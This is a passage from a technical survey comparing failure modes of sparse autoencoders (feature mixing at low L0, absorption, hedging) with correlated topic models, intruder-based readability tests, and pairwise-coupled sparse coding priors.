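An SAE can have a feature for every concept and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2.0. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2.0 recovered all five perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary, but training moved it away from that dictionary. The features for the four mutually uncorrelated concepts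 each gained a positive component of the fifth concept, but no component of one another.

With a correlation of −0.4, the component was negative. As the correlation varied from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and increased with its strength, with no mixing at zero correlation. Lowering L0 further made the mixing worse, and at an L0 below 1.7 the features hardly resembled the concepts.

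A larger experiment had 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered all of them at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. The common practice of choosing between SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0 would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully repair an SAE that had started with L0 too low, but one that had started with L0 too high still learned the correct features.

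Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can activate. The proof requires only that concepts sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated. Taken literally, it implies positive mixing for every such pair, because all the strengths in it are positive. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because the proof assumes an SAE without constant vectors. A constant vector can supply each concept's average, so the features only need to account for departures from that average, and the correlation determines the sign of these departures.

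The true L0 is unknown in language models, so the average absolute cosine similarity between features was used as a proxy. It rises when the same concept is mixed into many features, and in the toy data it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 features, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of features also worked best as classifiers at an L0 of around 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100. The proxy is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range above 200. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that the same L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others.

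### A large synthetic benchmark

These toy models have at most 50 concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a data set with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees in which a child can occur only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. Random correlations add further dependence. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features because, they argue, real SAEs also have fewer features than there are concepts.

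No SAE came close to perfect recovery. The best was a Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries to discourage absorption. Its average F1 score was about 0.88 at detecting the concepts closest to its features. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information. When the added correlations were stronger, most SAEs explained more of the variance but detected concepts slightly less well, as one would expect if their features mixed correlated concepts. The alignment between learned and true directions showed no clear trend. The complexity of the correlation pattern made almost no difference, and the ranking of the architectures stayed broadly the same with deeper trees.

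The small effect of correlation is weak evidence that correlation is harmless. Under the benchmark's formula, the correlation between the variables that determine whether two concepts occur typically has a magnitude of about 0.05 by default and less than 0.1 at the strongest setting. In the earlier example of genetics and disease, the correlation is 0.56. The benchmark also keeps the trees when the added correlations are zero, so the comparison never includes fully independent concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and overlapping directions overshadow the effect of correlation. Since the SAEs have one feature for every four concepts, the benchmark also cannot separate the effect of the prior from that of width.

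### Which failures come from the prior

The toy experiments can separate them, because their width and L0 can be set correctly. When Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE two features instead of one, it recovered both concepts perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. They used the same weak L1 penalty that had allowed hedging before, which still corresponded to a false factorial prior.

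The correlations in that test were only about 0.13 and −0.11, so that test alone would be modest evidence. *Sparse but Wrong* provides stronger evidence, since it reports perfect recovery at correlations of 0.4 and −0.4, and again with 50 concepts. The prior implied by BatchTopK also ignores which features occur together.

A false prior did no harm here because the concepts also occurred apart. In the positively correlated example with two features, the second concept appears alone in 7.5% of inputs and with the first in 5%. A composite feature would reduce the penalty on the 5%, but without a separate feature for the second concept, the SAE would reconstruct the 7.5% badly. In the animal and dog example, dog never occurs without animal, so both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs equally well and the penalty determines which one the SAE learns. In the experiment where 95% of the child's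 occurrences were with the parent, the result fell between these two.

| Failure | What the concepts must do | What drives it | What prevented it in toy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | One implies the other, or nearly so | Sparsity penalty or limit | Making the concepts independent |
| Hedging | Correlate | Reconstruction error, with too few features | A feature for every concept |
| Mixing at low L0 | Correlate | Reconstruction error, with too few active features | The correct L0 |

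Only absorption is clearly caused by the independence assumption. A structured prior cannot represent a concept if the dictionary has no feature for it, and it would not fix mixing if it kept the same limit on active features. TopK's implied prior fixes the number of active features, so a wrong L0 is in a sense also an error in the prior, but it concerns how many features are active, not which ones occur together.

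A learner can fail to recover the true concepts even when it correctly assumes they are independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE architectures on synthetic data with independent concepts, using settings that matched the data. Three of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts. Modelling correlation could not have improved these results because the concepts were uncorrelated.

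In language models, the three failures are much harder to separate. Nobody knows how many concepts there are or how many are active at once, so researchers cannot set the width and L0 correctly and then vary only the dependence between concepts. Some of the absorption in public SAEs may come from a low L0, because absorption increases as L0 falls. Better settings are unlikely to remove all of it, though. The word "short" always starts with S, so more text will never contain the concept "short" without the concept "starts with S", and widening the dictionary makes absorption more common.

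## Correlated topic models: better predictions, less readable topics

Topic modellers replaced the independence assumption early. Blei and Lafferty's correlated topic model changes only LDA's prior on topic proportions, adding a covariance between topics. The model usually predicted unseen text better than LDA, but in tests, human readers found its topics harder to make sense of.

### A Gaussian in place of the Dirichlet

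The correlated topic model generates a document's topic proportions in two steps:

1. Draw one number ηᵢ per topic, all of them jointly, from a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Exponentiate the numbers and divide each by the total: θᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + exp(η₃) + …).

The model then generates words as in LDA. Statisticians call this prior the logistic normal distribution and first used it for data such as the proportions of minerals in geological samples. Sampling from a Dirichlet also involves dividing positive numbers by their total, but those numbers are drawn independently.

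This example again uses the topics genetics, disease and X-ray astronomy. Every ηᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, genetics and disease have a covariance of 0.8, and astronomy is uncorrelated with both. If the genetics value is 1, the disease value averages 0.8 and the astronomy value averages 0. Exponentiating 1, 0.8 and 0 gives 2.72, 2.23 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives proportions of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. The table repeats this calculation for other genetics values, with disease and astronomy again at their averages.

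| Genetics value | Genetics / disease / astronomy, covariance 0.8 | The same, covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 / 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.42 / 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.46 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.11 / 0.11 |

When genetics grows, disease and astronomy shrink by the same factor if there is no covariance, as they do under a Dirichlet. With the covariance, astronomy accounts for nearly all of the decrease.

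The negative log probability of a set of values is ½(η − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(η − μ) plus a constant. In the example, this contains the term −2.2η₁η₂, where η₁ is the genetics value and η₂ the disease value. The term raises the probability when both values are high or both are low, much as −Js₁s₂ did for on/off features. A model with 100 topics has 4,950 pairs of topics, each with its own term.

Adding the same constant to every ηᵢ leaves the proportions unchanged, so only differences between the values matter. If three topics each had a variance of 1 and every pair had a covariance of 0.8, the proportions would behave as if the values were independent with variance 0.2. A positive covariance in Σ therefore indicates that two topics go together only if it is larger than the covariances around it.

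The logistic normal prior also cannot give a topic a share of exactly zero, and neither can the Dirichlet, as Than and Ho (2012) point out in *Managing sparsity, time, and quality of inference in topic models*. The correlated topic model therefore describes how topics' shares depend on each other, while an SAE would also need to represent dependence in which features are active.

### What the covariance costs

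In LDA, conjugacy allows a simple Gibbs sampling algorithm in which each step needs only counting and multiplication. The algorithm goes through the words one at a time and redraws each word's topic, given the current topics of all the other words. The probability of topic i is proportional to (nᵢ + αᵢ) times the word's probability in that topic, where nᵢ is the number of other words in the document currently assigned to topic i.

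With the logistic normal, the probability of η given the topic counts is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ nᵢηᵢ − N log Σᵢ exp(ηᵢ) − ½(η − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(η − μ))

where N is the number of words. The logarithm of a sum comes from dividing by the total, and because of it the integral over η has no closed form. Other sampling methods exist, but Blei and Lafferty judged them too slow for collections of millions of words.

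They instead used variational inference, which approximates the posterior (the distribution of the hidden quantities given the words) with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. Their family has an independent Gaussian for each ηᵢ, with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and a separate set of topic probabilities for each word. Finding the closest member is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the log probability of the document.

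The logarithm of the sum still causes trouble, since its average under the Gaussians has no formula either. Blei and Lafferty replaced it with something larger that does have one. For any positive numbers S and ζ,

log S ≤ S/ζ − 1 + log ζ

with equality when ζ = S. Here S is the sum of the exponentials, and its average is the sum of exp(mᵢ + vᵢ/2). The algorithm then adjusts each quantity in turn:

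- ζ becomes the average of S.
- The probability that a word belongs to topic i becomes proportional to exp(mᵢ) times the word's probability in topic i.
- A numerical search updates the means mᵢ, and another updates the variances vᵢ.

The covariance takes effect in the search for the means, which balances the number of words each topic seems to account for against a pull of −Σ⁻¹(m − μ). This pull raises the disease mean when the genetics mean is high. Suppose a document has a genetics value of 2 and contains a word that is equally probable under disease and astronomy and never occurs under genetics. With the covariance in the example above, the disease topic gets 83% of that word before the rest of the document is taken into account, compared with 50% if the covariance is zero.

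After processing every document, the algorithm re-estimates the topics, sets μ to the average of the means, and computes Σ from how the means vary across documents. It repeats this process until the bound stops improving. Although each document's approximate posterior treats the topics as independent, Σ can capture correlations because documents with a high genetics mean also tend to have a high disease mean.

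Later researchers returned to Gibbs sampling. According to *Dependent Multinomial Models Made Easy* (2015), a sampler from 2013 restores conjugate updates by adding auxiliary variables, but it updates one number at a time, which can make it slow when topics are correlated. That paper replaces step 2 of the recipe with a different map from Gaussian values to proportions, which lets the sampler update whole blocks of values at once, and finds this significantly more efficient.

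### Ten years of *Science* as a graph

Blei and Lafferty fitted 100 topics to 16,351 articles from *Science*, published from 1990 to 1999. The articles contained about 5.7 million words after they removed rare and very common terms. They drew a graph with topics as nodes to show how the topics were related.

An edge in this graph means that two topics are directly related, so they remain correlated after accounting for all the other topics. If genetics and drug development are correlated only because both are related to disease, the correlation disappears once we account for how much an article is about disease. In a Gaussian distribution, such a pair has a zero in the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹, and the graph leaves the two topics unconnected.

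Blei and Lafferty found the zeros with the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. They took the fitted means mᵢ of all documents as data and predicted each topic's value from those of all the others. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the topics with nonzero coefficients are that topic's neighbours. Two topics get an edge if each is a neighbour of the other. A stronger penalty gives a sparser graph.

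The resulting map has recognisable regions, such as a cluster of genetics topics and a group on neuroscience. Blei and Lafferty removed very rare topics and non-topical ones, such as front matter, by hand before printing it. The lasso method comes with a proof that it finds the true graph as the sample grows, but the proof assumes that one observes the variables. Here they are themselves estimates from a fitted model, so the proof does not cover this use. (Whether the topics themselves can be recovered when they are correlated is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

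### More topics and better predictions

Blei and Lafferty compared the correlated topic model with LDA numerically on a smaller collection, the 1,452 documents that *Science* published in 1960, with a vocabulary of 5,612 words. They fitted both models to nine-tenths of the documents and computed the log probability of the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once. LDA did best with about 30 topics and got worse with more. The correlated topic model did best with about 90 and assigned the held-out documents a higher probability than LDA did at every number of topics they tried.

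The best number of topics may differ because the two priors handle correlation differently. Splitting a broad biology topic into genetics, disease and cell biology produces topics that often occur together. A Dirichlet prior cannot represent this correlation, but a prior with a covariance matrix can learn it, so narrow topics hurt its predictions less.

The second comparison measured how well each model, with 50 topics, predicts the rest of a document from its first few words. The measure is perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. With only a few words observed, the correlated topic model's perplexity was nearly 200 words lower than LDA's, or roughly 10%. After some genetics words, the correlated model also raises the probability of disease words, whereas LDA does so only after disease words appear. The advantage shrinks as more of the document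 is observed. LDA did best on this collection with fewer than 50 topics, so the comparison may slightly overstate the correlated model's advantage.

### The intruder tests

Neither measure involves anyone reading a topic. Chang, Boyd-Graber, Blei and colleagues (2009) devised two tasks in *Reading Tea Leaves* to test whether topics make sense to people.

In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and tries to find the intruder. Five are a topic's most probable words, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people immediately pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the five topic words have little in common, people guess, and one in six guesses is right. A topic's model precision is the fraction of people who find the intruder. One LDA topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top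 words, and seven of the eight people who saw it wrongly chose "taxis" as the intruder.

In topic intrusion, a person sees the title and opening sentences of a document and four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is a random topic with a small share. The score is the topic log odds, which is the logarithm of the intruder's share minus the logarithm of the share of the topic the person chose, averaged over people. It is zero if everyone finds the intruder. If two people out of eight choose a topic with a share of 10%, and the intruder has a share of 0.1%, the score is about −1.2.

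Chang and colleagues fitted three models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models were LDA, the correlated topic model and probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), a predecessor of LDA that has no prior on topic proportions and fits them separately for each document. Eight workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk completed each task.

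They also measured prediction on the held-out 20% of documents. The table gives the average log likelihood per word (higher is better) and then the average rank, in the model's ordering of the vocabulary, of the words that occurred (lower is better).

| Corpus and topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.3214 / 784 | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
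| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | −7.2647 / 762 | −7.2834 / 785 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / 756 | −7.2382 / 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 / 962 | −7.5332 / 937 | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | −7.4385 / 880 | −7.4748 / 952 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | −7.3872 / 852 | −7.4355 / 945 |

The correlated topic model has the best rank in five of the six rows, but the best likelihood in only three. Its largest lead over LDA is on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where its perplexity is about 4% lower. With 50 topics, its likelihood is slightly worse than LDA's on both corpora.

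The order changed in the tests with readers. The correlated topic model generally scored worst on both tasks, and LDA did best in most of the word-intrusion comparisons. Higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision, and Chang and colleagues concluded that there is often a tradeoff between readability and prediction. This trend rests on few data points, since each model contributes only three per corpus, one for each number of topics. The evidence is stronger that a better likelihood did not guarantee more readable topics.

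### What the result condemns

The comparison changed several things at once, so the prior is only one of the possible culprits.

Chang and colleagues themselves noted that an intruder might come from a topic highly correlated with the one on display. If the topic is genetics and the intruder is "patients", a reader can easily miss it even though the genetics topic is coherent. This would happen more often with a model that splits themes into families of related topics.

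For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose a model has 100 topics, each with five close relatives, and intruders are drawn at random from the other topics. About 5% of intruders then come from a close relative. If readers normally find 80% of intruders but can only guess at those from close relatives, precision falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. With 20 close relatives per topic, it would fall to about 0.67. The confound can therefore easily explain a small gap, but it can explain a large one only if most topics have many close relatives.

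The topic-intrusion score could also be lower for the correlated topic model than for LDA even if readers gave exactly the same answers. Chang and colleagues fixed LDA's αᵢ at 1, which gives every topic a minimum share. For a typical *New York Times* article of about 120 words after filtering, with 50 topics, this minimum is 1/170, or about 0.6%. The correlated topic model's logistic normal has no such minimum. If a reader wrongly picks a topic with a 30% share, the penalty is 3.9 when the true intruder has a share of 0.6%, but 8.0 when it has 0.01%. Word intrusion is better evidence because it does not use the shares.

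Chang and colleagues also used few workers. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated that a study of this kind needs at least fifteen people per topic to detect differences reliably, almost twice as many as Chang and colleagues had. This makes any single comparison unreliable, but it is less of an objection to a pattern that recurred across two corpora and two tasks.

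The number of topics can't be the whole explanation, because all three models had the same number, but it may have played a part. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get more fine-grained. If a covariance matrix makes it easier for a model to use narrow topics, the correlated model's 100 topics may be narrower than LDA's 100.

The inference algorithm may well be why the correlated model's topics were less readable. Chang and colleagues fitted the model with Blei and Lafferty's original method. *Variational Inference in Nonconjugate Models* (Wang and Blei, 2012) later compared that method with two alternatives. The better one, Laplace inference, finds the most probable η for a document and fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the posterior around it. This Gaussian can include correlations between topics within the document, which the original method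 leaves out. On news articles from the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, Wang and Blei used the first half of each held-out document to predict the second half. Laplace inference always predicted best, while the original method behaved erratically and predicted worst. Wang and Blei suspect that the original method's bound is too loose.

So the readers in 2009 judged topics from a poorly fitted version of the correlated model. Wang and Blei did not show their topics to readers, and the earlier tests had found that better predictions don't guarantee readable topics. The intruder tests are good evidence against choosing topic models by likelihood, but weak evidence against the correlated prior itself.

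### A simpler change to the prior

Some of the correlated topic model's gain may come from its topic means rather than from correlation. Besides Σ, its prior has a mean μᵢ for each topic, so it can learn that some topics are common overall and others rare. The LDA model in the intruder study could not learn this because all its αᵢ were equal. The study did not include a correlated topic model with every covariance set to zero, which would have separated the two effects.

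In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum compared the usual symmetric Dirichlet prior with an asymmetric one, which allows unequal αᵢ but still has no term that links topics. They tried both priors on topic proportions and on the distribution of words within topics, using patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, newspaper articles and newsgroup postings. The asymmetric prior gave a clear improvement when used for topic proportions, but had no real benefit for word distributions, probably because it pushes all topics towards the same common words when they ought to be distinct.

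With 50 topics, replacing the symmetric prior with an asymmetric one raised the log probability per word on held-out patent abstracts from −6.18 to −6.13, which lowers perplexity by about 5%. This gain is slightly larger than the correlated topic model's largest lead over LDA in the intruder study, but the data differ, and the patent data suited the asymmetric prior because Wallach and colleagues had deliberately left in words such as "the" and "of". These words dominated many topics under the symmetric prior, whereas under the asymmetric prior most of them fell into a single heavily used topic, and other topics had top words such as "carbon", "nanotubes" and "catalyst".

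The topics also became more stable. When Wallach and colleagues raised the number of topics from 25 to 100, 80% of the words in the largest original topic ended up in seven topics. With the symmetric prior, those words were spread over many more. Estimating the αᵢ during fitting took little computing time. A run finished in under 30 minutes, compared with over four hours for a full Bayesian treatment, and was about as accurate.

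Wallach and colleagues ran no reader tests, so the only evidence that topics became more readable is the word lists they printed. These are fairly convincing, since a topic consisting of "the", "of" and "a" is useless. The equivalent in an SAE would be a separate penalty for each feature, lower for common features than for rare ones. This prior is still factorial, and any test of a structured prior should include it as a baseline. Otherwise, a gain from modeling unequal frequencies could be mistaken for a gain from modeling correlation.

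### Automated coherence and its critics

Testing topics on people is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would match people's judgments. Chang and colleagues' results suggested early on that this would be difficult. They found a correlation of only 0.109 between model precision and a dictionary-based measure of how similar the displayed words were.

The formula that caught on is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which rewards topics whose top words occur near each other in a reference collection. For a pair of words it is

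log[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −log P(both)

where each P is the fraction of short text windows that contain the word or words. If two words each occur in 1% of windows and both occur in 0.5%, the score is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. If they co-occur only as often as chance predicts, it is 0. A topic's coherence combines the scores of all pairs of its top words. A study from 2014 found that this agreed reasonably well with human judgements of LDA-like models, and researchers then largely stopped asking people. Of the 40 papers on neural topic models that Hoyle and colleagues examined, all of which claimed better coherence, none included a systematic human evaluation.

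Hoyle and colleagues tested the formula with LDA and two neural models, again on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. A neural model called D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated topics directly on a three-point scale. Across topics, the correlation between the automated and human scores never exceeded 0.48.

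They also estimated how often the automated scores lead to false conclusions. They drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the sets differed significantly in NPMI, the human scores showed no significant difference 31% to 48% of the time, depending on the task and reference collection. A related score did better, but its lowest error rate was still about one in five.

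Part of the discrepancy comes from obscure vocabulary. Words such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" constantly appear together in financial tables, so a topic made of them has an NPMI of 0.56, but readers rated it 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicaid", "medicare" and "hospitals" had an NPMI of only 0.13, yet 96% of readers found its intruder. Human tests can also give accurate topics low scores. A topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" accurately describes the newspaper's property listings, but only 23% of readers found the intruder, probably because "taxes" and "bedroom" seem unrelated out of context.

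In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 4,000 judgements from philosophy students on topics from philosophy-of-science journals, and again found that coherence scores and word intrusion do not always agree. They also found that in a specialised field, it matters how similar the intruder is to the topic's own words. The correlated topic model ran into the same difficulty. Language models have begun to replace human judges, but according to *ProxAnn* (2025), metrics based on them have no clear relation to human judgements of quality either.

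Prouteau and colleagues introduced a task that would be well suited to evaluating correlated models. A reader sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. The mixed sets combine words from a topic and the topic most similar to it, so the task directly measures whether similar topics are distinct, which word intrusion measures only incidentally. The six models they tested did not include the correlated topic model.

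### Reconstruction error as a measure of SAEs

Choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 resembles choosing topic models by likelihood, since squared error corresponds to a log likelihood. In an earlier toy example, this way of choosing SAEs favoured a dictionary of mixed features over the true one. The intruder study is another reason to distrust it.

Reconstruction error is a worse measure than perplexity in one respect. The correlated topic model gained most when it had to predict the rest of a document from only a few words, whereas an SAE receives the whole activation vector it has to reconstruct. A prior that links disease with genetics can help the SAE choose between codes that fit about equally well, but this barely changes the error. A closer equivalent of Blei and Lafferty's test would hide part of the vector, or add noise to it, and measure how well the code predicts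 the original. A good result would still not show that the features are readable.

Readability has to be tested separately, and the intruder task can also be used on SAE features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced the words with short text snippets. Four snippets activate a feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. On 56 features from TopK SAEs trained on a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The researchers did the task themselves, but a language model's scores on the same features had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so the test can be run on a large scale. Paulo and Belrose did not examine whether SAEs with lower reconstruction error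 score better.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) ran a similar test on topics built from SAE features, using GPT-4.1 to rate how well each topic's top features belong together. The topics mostly scored between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 3 on benchmark collections, though word-based topic models sometimes scored higher.

The same confound applies here. If a structured prior produces groups of related features, intruders will more often come from closely related features, and the features will seem less readable than they are. Random intruders can also hide faults. A feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" would pass the test easily, because a random snippet seldom contains "short" or another of its exceptions. Drawing intruders from inputs that activate correlated features would expose such gaps. A fair comparison of structured and factorial priors also requires intruders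 that are equally close to the feature under test in both dictionaries.

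## Pairwise dependence between features in sparse coding and autoencoders

In dictionary learning, the closest counterpart to a topic covariance matrix is a matrix with one number for each pair of features. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience have applied such matrices to images, with clear gains. Attempts to apply them to language model activations are more recent, and most of the favourable evidence comes from toy data.

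### A Boltzmann machine over the support

Where the correlated topic model deals with the sizes of topic shares, Peleg, Eldar and Elad (2010), in *Exploiting Statistical Dependencies in Sparse Representations for Signal Recovery*, modelled which features are active. They represented the support as a vector S, in which Sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and gave it the distribution of a Boltzmann machine, a standard model of interacting on/off variables:

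p(S) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ bᵢSᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ WᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ)

The bias bᵢ controls how often feature i is active, the coupling Wᵢⱼ links features i and j, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Given the support, the strength of each active feature is drawn independently from its own Gaussian.

A positive coupling makes two features tend towards the same state, both on or both off. A negative coupling makes them tend towards opposite states. For a pair of features,

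p(S₁ = 1 | S₂ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b₁ − 2W₁₂))

and when feature 2 is off, the sign of W₁₂ in this formula changes. The structured prior for genetics and disease in the earlier example corresponds to biases of about −0.67 and a coupling of about 0.87. The formula then gives disease a 60% chance when genetics is active and a 4% chance when it is not. If all couplings are zero, the prior is factorial, with a separate rate for each feature.

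In larger models, a coupling describes a direct relation between two features, like an edge in Blei and Lafferty's graph of *Science* topics.

These couplings make inference much harder. With m features, finding the most probable set of active features generally means comparing 2ᵐ candidates, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64 features. Peleg and colleagues therefore proposed a greedy search, which starts with no active features and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the posterior probability. The increase depends on how much the feature improves the fit, its bias, and its couplings with the other features, given their current states. The search stops when no addition increases the posterior probability.

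An exact solution is possible if the dictionary has as many directions as dimensions, all mutually perpendicular. The posterior is then another Boltzmann machine with the same couplings and new biases, a form of conjugacy like that in LDA. If each of the m features also interacts only with the L nearest features on either side in some ordering, the number of steps grows as 2ᴸ × m, which is about 33,000 for 64 features and L = 9. SAE dictionaries rarely meet the first condition, so they would need the greedy search or another approximation.

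### What the couplings gained on image patches

Peleg and colleagues tested the Boltzmann prior on 100,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from natural images, using fixed dictionaries of cosine patterns. Most pairs of patterns were nearly independent, but some were strongly dependent. The researchers added noise to the patches and compared their method with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method based only on reconstruction error. The Boltzmann prior reduced the remaining error by 0.84 to 1.23 decibels (about 9–13%) with 64 perpendicular patterns and by 0.21 to 0.96 decibels (about 2–10%) with 256 overlapping patterns.

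Some of this gain may not come from modeling dependence, because the Boltzmann model also learned how often each pattern occurs and its typical strength, both of which orthogonal matching pursuit ignores. A version with learned biases and zero couplings would have separated the two effects, just as an asymmetric Dirichlet would for topics. The dictionary was also fixed in advance, so the experiment shows that the prior can improve codes for known features, but not that it helps a learner find better features.

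### A learned interaction term for images

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, learned the dictionary and the couplings together. For an image x with noise of standard deviation σ, their code z minimises

‖x − Φz‖² / 2σ² + γ(Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ + ½ zᵀMz)

Here Φ is the dictionary, the activations cannot be negative, each feature has its own sparsity penalty λᵢ, and γ is a learned weight that depends on the noise level. The last term contains Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ for each pair of features. A negative Mᵢⱼ lowers the penalty when both features are active, so the signs are the reverse of those in the Boltzmann machine. For example, let γ = 1, λ = 1 for both genetics and disease, and M₁₂ = −0.8. If genetics has an activation of 1, the penalty per unit for slightly increasing disease from zero falls from 1 to 0.2.

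A strong enough coupling could remove the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example, coding a dog with separate animal and dog features had an L1 penalty of 2, compared with 1.41 for a composite feature. If we ignore the diagonal of M, the separate features have the lower total penalty when M₁₂ is below −0.59. However, a learner that fits M and the dictionary together may not find this solution. Once the animal feature stops firing on dogs, the two features never occur together, so the learned coupling could easily end up penalizing them for firing together.

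Inference sets all activations to zero, then updates them repeatedly. Each update accounts for how well the features match the image, how much they overlap, how they interact through M, and their sparsity penalties. It then sets any negative activations to zero. To train the model, Yun and colleagues added noise to images, inferred the codes, and adjusted the parameters to bring Φz closer to the clean images. This training favours a useful prior because the noisy image alone leaves much of the original uncertain.

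On greyscale photographs, the dictionary learned short edges at particular positions and orientations. M linked edges that lay along a common line, including edges too far apart to overlap, and so in effect captured the tendency of contours to continue.

Yun and colleagues also trained a model with M fixed at zero. In heavy noise, it filled empty regions with spurious edges, while the full model restored continuous contours. This is better evidence for couplings than the cosine-pattern experiment, because both models could learn a separate penalty for each feature. However, fixing M at zero also removes its diagonal, which contains one term per feature and could be part of a factorial prior. The diagonal strongly inhibited large activations in the full model, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the couplings.

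In the model trained on faces, more than 30% of the features had directions of almost zero length. These "detached" features add nothing visible to the reconstruction, but they influence other features through M. Removing their interactions greatly worsened denoising at high noise levels, and changes to the face, such as a shift of both eyes, were no longer coordinated. A similar result in a language model would complicate interpretation, since a detached feature has no useful direction to inspect or steer with. Researchers would have to infer its meaning from its couplings.

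### Autoencoders with a correlated Gaussian prior

One way to model pairwise dependence between features of network activations is to use a variational SAE. Its encoder produces a mean and a variance for each feature, samples an activation from the corresponding Gaussian, and passes it to the decoder. The loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior.

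Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, give the divergence for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and inverse covariance matrix Λ. The part that depends on the encoder's means μ is ½ μᵀΛμ, which has a term for each pair of features, as in the correlated topic model. An isotropic prior, which gives every feature the same variance and no correlations, produces no such terms.

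The group first tried variational SAEs on toy data, using codes with 32 entries and an L1 SAE for comparison:

| Toy data | Squared error: L1 / variational | Active features: L1 / variational |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 0.015 / 0.010 | 8 / 12 |
| Three features correlated at +0.8 | 0.025 / 0.018 | 10 / 14 |
| Three features correlated at −0.8 | 0.030 / 0.022 | 10 / 13 |
| Groups of both kinds | 0.028 / 0.020 | 11 / 14 |

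The variational model always had a lower error, but it also used more active features. Its relative advantage was 33% in the case without correlated groups and 27–29% in the others, so the gain probably did not come from modelling correlation. These figures measure reconstruction, not whether the learned directions match the true ones. Because the toy codes were drawn from a Gaussian, many sets of directions would have fitted the data equally well. A later section discusses this ambiguity.

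The negative case also cannot be exactly as described, because three variables can't all have a correlation of −0.8 with one another. The lowest correlation all three pairs can share is −0.5. If two variables both tend to be low when the third is high, they will tend to be low together.

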